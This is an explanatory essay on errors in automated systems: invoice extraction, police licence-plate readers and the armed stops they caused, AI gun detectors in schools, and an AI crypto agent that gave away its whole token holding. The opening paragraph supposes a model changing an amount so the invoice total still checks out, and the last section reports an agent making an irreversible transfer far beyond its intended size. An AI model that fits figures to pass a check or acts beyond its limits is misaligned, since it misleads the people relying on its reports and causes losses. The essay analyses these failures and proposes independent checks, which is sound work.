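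Suppose the model misreads the amount for the 12 chairs as €1,178 and then lowers the delivery charge to minus €18 so that the net total still comes to €1,900. The negative charge looks odd, and 12 chairs at €94 cost €1,128, not €1,178. But if the model had left out the quantities and unit prices, the only arithmetic check left would be the sum, which would pass. Changing amounts to fit the total could also hide a supplier's mistake in the printed total.

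A second program can reduce this risk by searching the page's text for each extracted value, since an invented tax or altered price usually won't appear there. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* treats a value that can't be found in the source as the strongest sign of a hallucination. This search complements the arithmetic check, because a number copied from the wrong line is on the page but usually breaks a sum. Neither check catches a wrong scale. The search also depends on the OCR program, which may have misread the number, so an invoice with a missing match should go to a person rather than be rejected outright.

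Many bills, such as electricity or telephone bills, have no purchase order. A company can compare them with earlier bills from the same supplier, as utilities compare meter readings with past usage. An amount 1,000 times smaller than last month's would stand out. A first bill from a new supplier has no earlier bill to compare it with, so someone has to read the heading.

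## Number plates misread by police cameras

Police plate readers compare each number with a list of wanted vehicles and set off an alarm when they find a match. Most misread plates match nothing and do no harm, but the few that match a wanted vehicle can lead police to stop an innocent driver at gunpoint.

### From a passing car to an alert

A plate reader is a camera on a pole or a police car. Its software finds the plate in each picture, reads the characters and looks them up in a hot list of plates from stolen cars and vehicles linked to crimes or missing people. If the plate is on the list, officers get an alert.

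The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) describes the lists the department uses, which come from the state, the city police and the county sheriff. An entry stays on the state list until the agency that made it removes it. The alert doesn't immediately show the reason for the entry, so officers have to look it up. They often respond with a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup, a helicopter and a supervisor, draw their weapons and order everyone out of the car.

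American plates have no check digits, so one wrong character usually produces another valid number. Suppose one in 1,000 possible numbers is on the police watch list, and each of a plate's seven characters looks like one other character, as O looks like 0. A single error could then turn the plate's number into any of seven others. The chance that at least one of them is on the list is 1 − 0.999⁷, or about 0.7%. In a town with 100,000 cars, about 700 innocent drivers could trigger an alert through a single misread character. If the list is ten times as long, the number rises to about 6,800.

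### Accurate cameras and mostly false alerts

Police figures from Roseville, California, show that 1,011 of 1,427 camera alerts for stolen vehicles or serious crimes, or 71%, were misreads. The cameras come from Flock Safety, the leading supplier, which has at various times claimed an accuracy of 93% to 99%, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*.

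Both figures could be true. Suppose a million cars pass and the cameras misread 2% of the plates. That gives 20,000 wrong numbers, and if one in 1,000 of them is on the list, there are 20 false alerts. If only eight of the million cars are wanted, there are about eight correct alerts, so 20 of 28 alerts are false, which is also 71%. Adding the plates of cars that never come to town to the list increases the false alerts but not the correct ones.

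Hughes (2026) calculates in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* that even at 99% accuracy, Flock's cameras would misread 200 million of the 20 billion plates they scan each month. Only a tiny share of those misreads would match a plate on an alert list, so the total is a poor guide to how many drivers are at risk. The share of alerts that are false is more useful to an officer who has just received one.

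A stricter confidence threshold could prevent some false alerts, but it might also cause the cameras to miss more wanted vehicles. Jalopnik reports that Roseville's cameras have already missed some. Carscoops (2026) reports that internal emails show Flock engineers working on recurring accuracy problems, and that the police still use the system because it helps them solve crimes.

### Green v. City and County of San Francisco

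On the night of 30 March 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car misread the plate of Denise Green's burgundy Lexus, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750. The Ninth Circuit's *Denise Green v. City & County of San Francisco* (2014) describes what followed.

Officer Alberto Esparza couldn't read the plate in the blurred photograph or see it on the car. He already had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the number, 5SOW750, in case another officer could act on it, and described the car as a dark Lexus. The dispatcher confirmed that the plate was wanted and said it belonged to a grey GMC truck.

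Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard this and saw Green drive past. The first three characters of her plate matched, but he didn't read the rest, even when he stopped behind her at a red light. He waited for backup before pulling her over. At least four officers pointed guns at her, and Kim handcuffed her on her knees. After searching her and the car and finding nothing, he checked her full plate, which had never been reported stolen. ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error* quotes one officer asking, "It's not a seven?" and another replying, "No, three five zero." Green, a 47-year-old with no criminal record, said the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes, while the police said it was much shorter.

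The San Francisco police told officers to verify an alert by reading the plate on the car and then confirming that the number was wanted. Nobody read the plate, so the second check could not catch the camera's mistake. The dispatcher looked up the misread number and found that it was wanted.

Green sued, and a district court ruled against her without a trial. It found that Kim had made a reasonable mistake in assuming that Esparza had checked the plate. The appeals court reversed the ruling in May 2014. It said, and the city did not dispute, that an unconfirmed alert alone does not give police the reasonable suspicion they need to stop a car. Kim could have relied on Esparza if Esparza had checked the plate and got it wrong. But Esparza hadn't said whether he had checked it, and a jury could find it unreasonable to take his silence as confirmation.

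The mismatch between the Lexus and the truck was another reason to check. A mismatch can mean that the camera misread the plate or that a thief switched the plates, and an officer can tell which by reading the plate on the car. The city argued that the mismatch suggested switched plates, and the Los Angeles review did find 24 stolen plates on vehicles that nobody had reported stolen. But Kim admitted that if he had read the whole plate, he would have had no grounds for the stop.

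The court left a jury to decide whether the stop was lawful, whether it amounted to an arrest and whether the officers used excessive force. It did not rule that the police had violated Green's rights, but it refused to give Kim immunity from the lawsuit at that stage.

### Misread plates from 2023 to 2026

Misreads have continued to cause armed stops. In Española, New Mexico, a camera read the 2 at the end of a plate as a 7, according to a lawsuit described in CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*. The digital rights group EFF says officers held the driver, Jaclynn Gonzales, at gunpoint and put her 12-year-old sister in the back of a patrol car. CBS News reports that officers handcuffed the girl.

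The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) lists this and many other cases. The institute represents residents who are suing two cities over their cameras, but its list links to original sources.

| Place and date | Misread | What the police did |
|---|---|---|
| Española, New Mexico, July 2023 | 2 as 7 | Held two sisters at gunpoint |
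| Toledo, Ohio, April 2024 | 7 as 2 | Held a driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours |
| Morristown, Tennessee, June 2024 | O as 0 | Held two grandparents at gunpoint in front of their three-year-old granddaughter |
| Sherwood, Arkansas, February 2026 | X as Y | Handcuffed a couple whose six-week-old baby was in the car |
| Gunnison, Colorado, September 2026 | One character | Stopped a mother and two teenagers at gunpoint |

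In its original count of 27 cases since 2018, the institute found that the machine was at fault in about a third. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed. Officers pointed guns in nearly two thirds of all the cases. Armed stops are more likely to reach the press or a court, so the share among all mistaken stops may be lower.

The police have often blamed the equipment or the plate. In York County, South Carolina, the sheriff's office blamed a tinted plate cover for a misread in 2024. In Sherwood, the police first blamed the camera, but the officer also blamed the border around the plate in his incident report, which Carscoops obtained. According to the report, he visually confirmed the plate before the stop. If so, he misread it the same way the camera did, perhaps because he already expected to see Y. BroBible's *Arkansas Cops Order Family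 Out Of SUV At Gunpoint* reports that the couple were already in handcuffs when an officer discovered the error after radioing the plate to dispatch. It would have been more useful to radio the plate before the stop.

In Gunnison, the officer called the dispatcher before stopping the car, according to The Denver Focal's *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026), which draws on the police report and body camera video. The plate in the alert differed from the car's by one character, and the picture was blurred. The dispatcher found no record of a stolen car, even when the officer asked for a second search with the letter O in place of a zero. The officer still stopped the car at gunpoint, and recognised one of the teenagers from his work at her school. The stolen plate belonged to a trailer. The police department apologised and stopped responding to Flock alerts.

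A camera can also leave characters out. In the summer of 2026, four police cars in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded Joel Feder, a journalist who was testing a Range Rover. Fox 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* reports that the system had read his plate, 3410 DTM, as 34 DTM. The officers kept their hands on their holsters but didn't draw their guns.

Both the camera and the police entry contributed to the error. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes Feder's account that the stolen plate was 34 03 DTM, with the second pair of digits in smaller type. The police had entered it as 34 DTM, so both plate numbers were missing the digits that distinguished them. Flock said that police want alerts for partial matches and that officers learn to verify them. Partial matches can help when a witness remembers only part of a plate,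 but they make the officer's check more important and should be clearly marked as partial in the alert.

### The right characters from the wrong state

On 2 August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was taking four girls from her family to a nail salon. The officers ordered them out at gunpoint and made the girls, aged 6 to 17, lie face down in a car park. They handcuffed two of them, aged 12 and 17.

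The camera had apparently read the number correctly. According to TribLive, Gilliam's car had Colorado plates, and the stolen vehicle was a Montana motorcycle with the same plate number. Aurora's police chief, quoted by KVIA, said the system "reads the numbers and not the state". The Institute for Justice, however, lists the case as a misread.

Colorado police mistakenly held a Black woman and four children at gunpoint after a camera system matched their SUV's plate to an alert for a motorcycle with the same number from another state. The system had read every character correctly, so a confidence score could not have caught the error. Each state issues its own plates, so a system that ignores the state can confuse two vehicles that share a number. The officers could have caught the mistake without technical knowledge by comparing the SUV with the alert, but The Hill's *Black woman and four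 children mistakenly held at gunpoint suing Colorado police* reports that they had failed to read that the alert was for a motorcycle.

Aurora police said the confusion may also have arisen because someone had stolen Gilliam's SUV that February, though she got it back the next day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). An old theft report could have made a false alert seem more credible. According to Wyoming Public Media, prosecutors called what happened "unacceptable and preventable" but did not charge the officers. The city settled for $1.9 million in 2024.

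People make the same error without a camera. In 2023, an officer in Frisco, Texas, looked up an Arkansas plate under "AZ" (Arizona) instead of "AR", and officers then held an innocent family at gunpoint, according to the Associated Press' *Texas police officer holds innocent family at gunpoint after making typo*. A second officer could have caught the error by reading the plate and state from the car.

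### Which check catches which error

Sometimes the camera reads the plate and the state correctly, but the list they are checked against is out of date. In August 2026, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped a woman at gunpoint because of an alert linking her car to a murder in Milwaukee. Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake* reports that Milwaukee police should have deleted the alert days earlier, and that officers stopped her twice in one week.

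| Check before the stop | San Francisco, a 3 read as a 7 | Aurora, same number in another state | Brookfield, alert not deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every character on the car | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Compare the state, make and colour | Raises doubt | Catches it | Misses it |
| Look up the car's own plate and state | Catches it | Catches it | May miss it |
| Ask the agency that made the entry | Misses it | May miss it | Should catch it |

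Outdated entries are a problem in Los Angeles too. In August and September 2025, officers there confirmed 161 alerts as correct readings but later found that the cars were not stolen. The inspector general's review doesn't say that police pulled over all 161 drivers, although 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* counts them all as stops. The department blamed other agencies and owners for delays in clearing plates. A search of the live database can't catch such an error until someone updates the record.

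### What the rules require

The United States has no federal law specifically on plate readers, according to CBS News. The constitutional ban on unreasonable seizures still applies, and the Green decision binds federal courts in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. A 2015 California law requires police to publish a usage and privacy policy for plate readers, but how officers verify a reading depends largely on their department.

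In 2010 the International Association of Chiefs of Police issued a model policy, quoted in the Green judgment, under which officers should compare the plate with the alert before a stop and check its current status "when circumstances allow". Los Angeles requires only that officers "attempt to verify" the record. Under that wording, an officer who tried but failed to verify the record because the photograph was illegible might still be able to make the stop.

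Roseville's rules are stricter. A dispatcher compares the picture with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed it whether the vehicle is still wanted. An officer must then find the car, read its plate and repeat the number to the dispatcher. The officer may stop the car only if everything matches and the case is still active. By the department's own count, none of its 1,011 misreads led to a stop or arrest, which suggests that careful checking can make even a very unreliable alert fairly safe to use.

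### Urgent alerts and the time a check takes

Police argue that they can't delay acting on some alerts. Pat Yoes, president of the Fraternal Order of Police, told CBS News that plate readers are "extraordinarily important" when a life is in immediate danger, such as in an abduction. A car can also turn off or leave the area while an officer is checking, and a plate is hard to read at night from a moving vehicle.

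But reading seven characters takes seconds, and a high-risk stop already involves waiting for backup. Kim had time at the red light, and the Gunnison officer had time for two database searches. In a real abduction, stopping the wrong car also wastes time that officers need to find the right one. An officer who is too far away to read the plate can keep following the car, as Kim did, until he is close enough.

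At five minutes each, Roseville's 1,427 alerts would take about 119 hours to check. Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts* reports that Oakland, also in California, had more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025, or about 3,000 a day. Even at one minute each, checking them would take about 50 hours of work every day. Officers there left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off.

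## A snack bag reported as a gun

An officer can check a plate reader's alert against the plate on the car. A gun detector's alert is harder to verify on the spot because the object may be out of sight by the time police arrive. On the evening of 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, and handcuffed him because a school's camera system had reported a gun. They found only an empty Doritos bag, and three officials had already reviewed the alert and cancelled it.

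### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He finished his Doritos and put the bag in his pocket, according to The Baltimore Banner. The county's schools use software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, that searches video from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the following timeline.

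| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The principal, Kate Smith, had received the alert as a text message. She opened the linked video, paused it and enlarged the image. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the incident, found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation text. The Baltimore Banner reports that Smith said she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who told her they had cleared the school grounds.

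Under the district's procedure, Smith had no part in deciding whether to call the police. The safety department reviews each alert and calls the police if it looks real, and other staff receive notifications only "for awareness purposes". But the cancellation ended the process only within Omnilert's software, and Smith could still reach the police through the resource officer, who called the local station because school hours were over. A screenshot of the alert wouldn't show a later cancellation, and the students' lawyers say Smith had sent one to the officer, who forwarded it.

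Officers arrived in response to "a suspicious person with a weapon", a description that left out the cancellation and the fact that the report came from a camera. In WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen recalls "like eight cop cars" and officers pointing guns at him. The lawyers say officers also handcuffed and searched three of his friends. According to WMAR-2 News, several officers later studied the picture from the alert and concluded that the object looked more like a bag than a weapon. They might not have drawn their guns if they had looked at the picture on the way.

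### What triggered the alert

Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the bag's colours and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. The inspector general put more weight on the position and angle of Allen's hand, and described an unidentified item sticking out slightly beyond his fingers. When police showed Allen the picture, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

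A typical image detector scores many overlapping regions of each video frame, so several boxes usually surround the same object. The software keeps the box with the highest score and compares that score with the threshold. Some systems also require a high score in several frames in a row, which removes detections caused by brief reflections. A distant handgun may occupy only a few dozen pixels, so the network may rely partly on what surrounds the gun, including the hand. That could explain how a snack bag got a high score.

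Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that the students' lawsuit puts the score at 90%. Even if the developers had calibrated the score, it would not necessarily mean a 90% chance of a gun at Kenwood. Suppose they calibrated it on a set of pictures in which half the objects were guns. In that set, nine in ten objects that score 90% are guns, so a gun is nine times as likely as a harmless object to get this score. If only one in 10,000 of the objects the software examines at a school is a gun, about 1,111 harmless objects get this score for every gun that does, so an object with this score has about a 0.09% chance of being a gun.

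The inspector general also looked into complaints that the software singled out students of colour, and found no bias, reasoning that the software analyses moving objects, not race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. Davis also questions whether the principal would have reported white students. A detector that takes no account of race can still make more errors for some groups, for example if dark skin and a dark object are harder to separate in poor light. Investigators could test this by comparing false alarm rates for people of different skin tones holding the same objects.

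### Why almost all the alerts are false

Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms means missing more guns. Because guns are so rare in schools, most alerts can be false at any practical threshold. Suppose that 7,000 cameras, roughly the number in Baltimore County, run for ten hours on each of 180 school days, for a total of 12.6 million camera-hours a year, and that ten guns a year appear in plain view of a camera. The detection and false-alarm rates in this table are invented.

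| Threshold | Camera-hours per false alarm | Guns detected | False alerts a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 9 of 10 | 12,600 | 0.07% |
| 0.7 | 10,000 | 8 of 10 | 1,260 | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 5 of 10 | 126 | 3.8% |

At the highest threshold, about 25 of every 26 alerts are false, and the detector misses half the guns. The middle row already describes a very accurate detector, which makes one mistake in 36 million frames if it examines one frame a second. For half of its alerts to be real, it could raise only eight false alarms a year across all 7,000 cameras. At that rate, a single camera running day and night would produce a false alarm about every 180 years.

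Baltimore County's staff received thousands of alerts in about two years, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. According to Matthews, the inspector general also found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. At that rate, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached staff, and fewer than four justified calling the police.

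The inspector general's finding doesn't quite support the lawsuit's allegation that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so an alert can be reasonable even when police aren't needed.

The number of false alerts also doesn't measure how many guns the system misses. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which had Omnilert's software. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, according to WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told NBC News that the gun was not visible to the cameras, according to Futurism. If so, a lower threshold would not have helped, because the software had no image of the gun to score. The student argues in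 the lawsuit that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on distance, lighting and camera position.

### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, seven weeks after the Kenwood incident, a similar system reported a rifle at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The supplier, ZeroEyes, has its own employees look at each picture before sending an alert. They passed on an image of what seemed to be a man in camouflage aiming a rifle down a hallway, and the school went into lockdown.

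The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) describes the search, based on the police report. An officer went through classrooms but couldn't find the man or hear any commotion. Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. He found a student with a clarinet in the band room, where children were hiding. The student was dressed as a soldier from a Christmas film for a dress-up day, and said he didn't know he had been holding the clarinet in a way that would set off an alert. Police took no further action.

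The boy's costume helps explain the mistake. WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025) reports that he also wore a tactical vest and held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The principal's letter to families didn't mention the costume and asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. One parent complained that the omission had led people to joke about a system that she thought had done its job. The district said the system had worked as intended. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school."

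At Kenwood, the district's reviewers made the right decision within two minutes, but neither the principal nor the responding officers knew about it. The company's reviewers made the wrong decision at Lawton Chiles, but dispatchers noticed the likely error and told the officer while he was still searching. Staff at the school knew it was a dress-up day, and the reviewers probably didn't. A call to the school office might have explained the camouflage, though not the apparent rifle.

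### Do reviewers simply agree with the software?

Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union thinks human review has a built-in weakness. If a person gets a computer alert that there is a gun and that seconds may be critical, he argues, "that person is going to err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Doctors who sign AI-written notes may be prone to it too.

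A reviewer may also forward a doubtful picture as a matter of policy. Alaimo says school and police officials want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". Hiding the software's score or giving reviewers more video might reduce automation bias, but would do little about a policy of reporting every doubtful object.

The Baltimore County figures suggest that reviewers don't simply agree with the software. If people made most of the decisions behind the 96% figure, Omnilert's staff rejected the great majority of what the software flagged. Yet fewer than one in 100 of the alerts they forwarded required the police, which is what a policy of reporting doubtful objects would produce. At Kenwood, Omnilert's reviewers forwarded the picture of the bag, according to the lawsuit, and the district's officials then overruled both them and the software. The company's reviewers may have been less strict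 because they knew someone else would look at the picture before anyone called the police.

A school district could measure automation bias by showing reviewers a mix of old false alarms and staged pictures of real guns. Only half the reviewers would see the software's box and score with each picture. If those reviewers reported a gun in 20% of the harmless pictures and the others in 5%, the effect of the alert would be 15 percentage points. The staged pictures would also show how many real guns each group missed.

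Frequent false alarms can lead reviewers to dismiss real guns. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warns of "alarm fatigue", in which people stop taking alerts seriously. If fewer than four in 10,000 flagged objects justify calling the police, a reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right more than 99.9% of the time but would miss every gun.

### When a doubtful alert justifies sending police

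Alaimo said of the clarinet that it "was better to dispatch [police] than not dispatch". Whether he is right depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, C the cost of an armed response to a harmless person, and L the loss that a prompt response to a real gun would prevent. Sending police is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + L).

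If L is 100 times C, police should go when p is above about 1%. If L is 1,000 times C, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's staff required the police, so sending officers to all of them would be hard to justify at the first ratio but might be justified at the second. A person who thinks mainly of school shootings will choose a high ratio, which is hard to call unreasonable.

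Still, L is smaller than the full harm of a shooting. Someone will usually call the police once shots are fired, so an early alert prevents only the harm that an officer could stop by arriving sooner, and the officer may still be too late. C includes the chance that an officer shoots a child who reaches into his pocket for a bag of crisps, as well as lasting harm to people who are physically unhurt. Davis told The Baltimore Banner that his grandson is now in therapy and avoids the benches where he was sitting that evening.

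The formula also allows only a full response or none, but a school can take less drastic steps first. The less harm a step does when there is no gun, the lower the probability of a gun needed to justify it.

| Step | Cost if there is no gun | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the live video and the seconds before the alert | A minute of staff time | For every alert |
| Ask someone at the school about the person | A few minutes | When the video doesn't settle the matter |
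| Lock the doors and keep students inside | Fear and lost lessons | When a gun remains a real possibility |
| Send police, with the picture and a warning that nobody has confirmed the gun | A tense encounter | When a gun remains a real possibility |
| Point guns at someone | A risk of killing an innocent person | When officers see a weapon or have other strong evidence |

A school may not have time to work through these steps one by one, but some of them can happen at once. Police can start driving while a reviewer watches the live video, and turn back if the object is harmless, such as a clarinet. At Kenwood, urgency was a weak reason to skip a check. When Smith reported the alert, it was 13 minutes old and no one had fired a shot. Officials had also cancelled it, which made a gun far less likely than with a new alert.

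### How to make a cancellation reach everyone

Police can set out early only if someone can reliably call them back. Omnilert's alert about Allen went to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police. If each recipient independently has a 5% chance of missing a cancellation, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Most people who miss it will do nothing, but one phone call is enough to start an armed response. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

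The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. With text messages, the picture and the cancellation arrive separately, and the recipient has to connect them. An app could print "cancelled" across the picture, where someone who had zoomed in would still see it. However, someone could still forward an old screenshot.

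The police dispatcher is better placed to catch that mistake. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four students, recommends that cancellations go into the dispatch system automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers. The alert had been cancelled more than ten minutes before the resource officer called the station, so this check would probably have stopped the response. The check works only if the caller mentions that the report came from a camera, because a report of just "a suspicious person with a weapon" gives the dispatcher no reason to look for an alert. The group also wants dispatchers to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert.

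The district has relied mainly on training. In November 2025, it retrained its administrators and told them to contact its safety or school directors if an alert worries them. It had reportedly trained principals in person before activating the system, but the inspector general couldn't confirm this because nobody produced attendance records. Training may help a principal remember whom to call, but a check that works even when she forgets is more dependable. *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (Hoodline, 2025) reports that the system raised another false alarm in the district the same month as the retraining.

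Nobody involved in the response at Kenwood has accepted much blame. Omnilert expressed regret but said its system had worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people for review. The police said their officers had acted "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". The district called for more training but said the technology had worked as intended. Each statement may be accurate about one part of the process, but the failure was largely in how information passed between the parts. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points".

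The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Their complaint alleges that school officials "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" against false alerts, according to Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (2026). They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using the system until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. At Kenwood, an officer arrived six minutes after the weapon was reported and never received the cancellation. The district still stood by the system two days after the suit was filed, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes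 the state's ongoing two-year study of how schools can detect weapons and report them quickly to the police.

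## Transfers and trades far above the intended size

A cryptocurrency transfer can't be reversed, unlike a police response to a false alarm, which a dispatcher can call off on the way. On 22 February 2026, a stranger on X asked an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, then worth about $320. SOL is the currency of Solana, a blockchain (a public record of transactions). The agent sent him its entire holding of about 52 million LOBSTAR tokens.

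Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use tools such as a wallet. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he gave the agent $50,000 in SOL to turn into $1 million and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created the LOBSTAR token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. When people begged the agent for money, it would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send them the tokens and post something mocking.

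### Why the valuations differ

The agent valued the gift at a quarter of a million dollars in its post about the mistake. HodlFM (2026) reports that the transaction page showed $441,788, and Pash later gave a figure of roughly $450,000. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000.

Part of the difference comes from the token's quickly changing price. HodlFM reports that the price rose from $0.0038 to about $0.011, which would make 52.4 million tokens worth between $199,000 and $576,000. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* says they were worth $250,000 at the time of the transfer and over $420,000 later, but HodlFM gives the higher figure as their value when they were transferred.

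The recipient got much less because few people were ready to buy. Many such tokens trade against a pool that contains both tokens and money, and a simple pool keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $50,000, so that a token costs $0.005. If someone sells it 50 million tokens, nominally worth $250,000, the pool then has six times as many tokens and a sixth of the money, about $8,300. The seller gets about $41,700. Molly White similarly argues in her newsletter, writing about the Trump family's cryptocurrency, that multiplying price by quantity is a poor way to value a large holding when a sale would collapse the price.

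Pash couldn't have sold the tokens for $450,000 either, and people he didn't know had given him most of them for free. But even $40,000 is 125 times what the stranger asked for.

### A misplaced decimal or a forgotten holding

On the day of the transfer, an X user called Branch suggested that the agent was trying to send 52,439 tokens. A blockchain stores an amount as a whole number, and each token's settings place the decimal point. LOBSTAR has six decimal places. If software prepares a transfer as though the token had nine, the amount is 1,000 times too large, and 52,439 tokens become 52,439,000. HodlFM and ForkLog (2026) reported this as one user's theory, but Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* stated it as fact.

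Pash, writing as pashpashpash, gave a different explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent had stopped working because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit, and the model's provider rejected every request that included the faulty message. Before shortening a long conversation, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts to a file, but this conversation crashed first. Pash had to start a new session. The agent's saved files, including its personality and notes, survived, but they contained no mention of the tokens it had received from strangers.

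Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It recovered the habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but not the state of its wallet. When the next request came, it bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance, found 52 million tokens and treated them all as the new purchase.

The evidence favours Pash's account, mainly because the transfer emptied the wallet. If the agent had chosen an amount and mistakenly multiplied it by 1,000, the result would have matched the balance only by coincidence, whereas sending whatever balance it found would always empty the wallet. Branch's figure of 52,439 adds little, since it is just the amount sent divided by 1,000. That many tokens were worth between $250 and $440 at the reported valuations, close to the price of 4 SOL, but the same would be true of any holding worth roughly a thousand times the tip.

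Pash's account is his own reconstruction of what happened inside a language model. Readers can check part of it, because the $300 purchase should appear on the public blockchain shortly before the transfer.

Some later summaries fit neither explanation. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes an autonomous system misreading a plain-language instruction, and the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* also attributes the transfer to a misread request. According to Pash, the agent processed both the request for 4 SOL and the balance of 52 million correctly, so a confidence score for either number would have been justifiably high. The agent used a correct number for the wrong purpose, much like the models that enter an invoice's net total as the total due.

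Some X users suspected a publicity stunt. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* (Godbole, 2026) reports one user's observation that the recipient moved the proceeds to another wallet that already held $50,000. That casts doubt on the story about an uncle with tetanus from a lobster, but doesn't show that the recipient knew Pash. There was a motive for a stunt, because the agent's wallet earned a fee on every LOBSTAR trade. Pash wrote that attention to the mistake drove so much trading that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. HodlFM found no public confirmation that anyone had staged the transfer.

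### Which checks would have stopped the transfer

Suppose a separate program, which the agent can't change, checks each transfer before the wallet approves it. Unlike an instruction to make no mistakes, this program can limit what the agent sends. The limits in this table are invented.

| Check | If the decimal point was wrong | If the agent took its balance for the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| At most $1,000 per transfer | Stops it | Stops it |
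| At most twice the dollar value of the request | Stops it | Stops it |
| At most 5% of the wallet's total value | Stops it | Stops it |
| Simulated run, judged by the agent | Probably stops it | Probably misses it |
| One-hour delay and a message to the owner | Stops it if he looks | Stops it if he looks |
| Balance compared before and after the purchase | Misses it | Stops it |

The first two checks work only if the program doesn't rely on the agent's own figures. If the agent made a decimal error, its intended amount of 52,439 tokens would look fine, so the program has to check the amount in the finished transaction. If the agent forgot that it already held tokens, it would value them at the $300 it had just spent, so the program has to get the market price from another source.

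The limit on the share of the balance that can be sent should apply to the whole wallet. The agent usually gave away all the LOBSTAR it had just bought, so a limit on the share of that one token could block ordinary tips. If the wallet held $50,000 in SOL and $250,000 in LOBSTAR, a $320 tip would be about 0.1% of the total, and the full LOBSTAR holding would be 83%.

Simulating a transaction shows its effect without carrying it out. Here, a simulation would have shown a remaining balance of zero, which is a clear warning if the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and should have had more than 52 million left. But an agent that mistakes its whole balance for its latest purchase will expect zero. The simulation is much more useful if another program compares the value leaving the wallet with the request.

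A delay is useful only if someone looks at the transfer in time. Pash found out because people on X tagged him, but they wouldn't have known about a transfer still waiting for approval. The program would have to alert him itself and give the amount in dollars, since someone who has just woken up is unlikely to know what "52,439,000 LOBSTAR" is worth.

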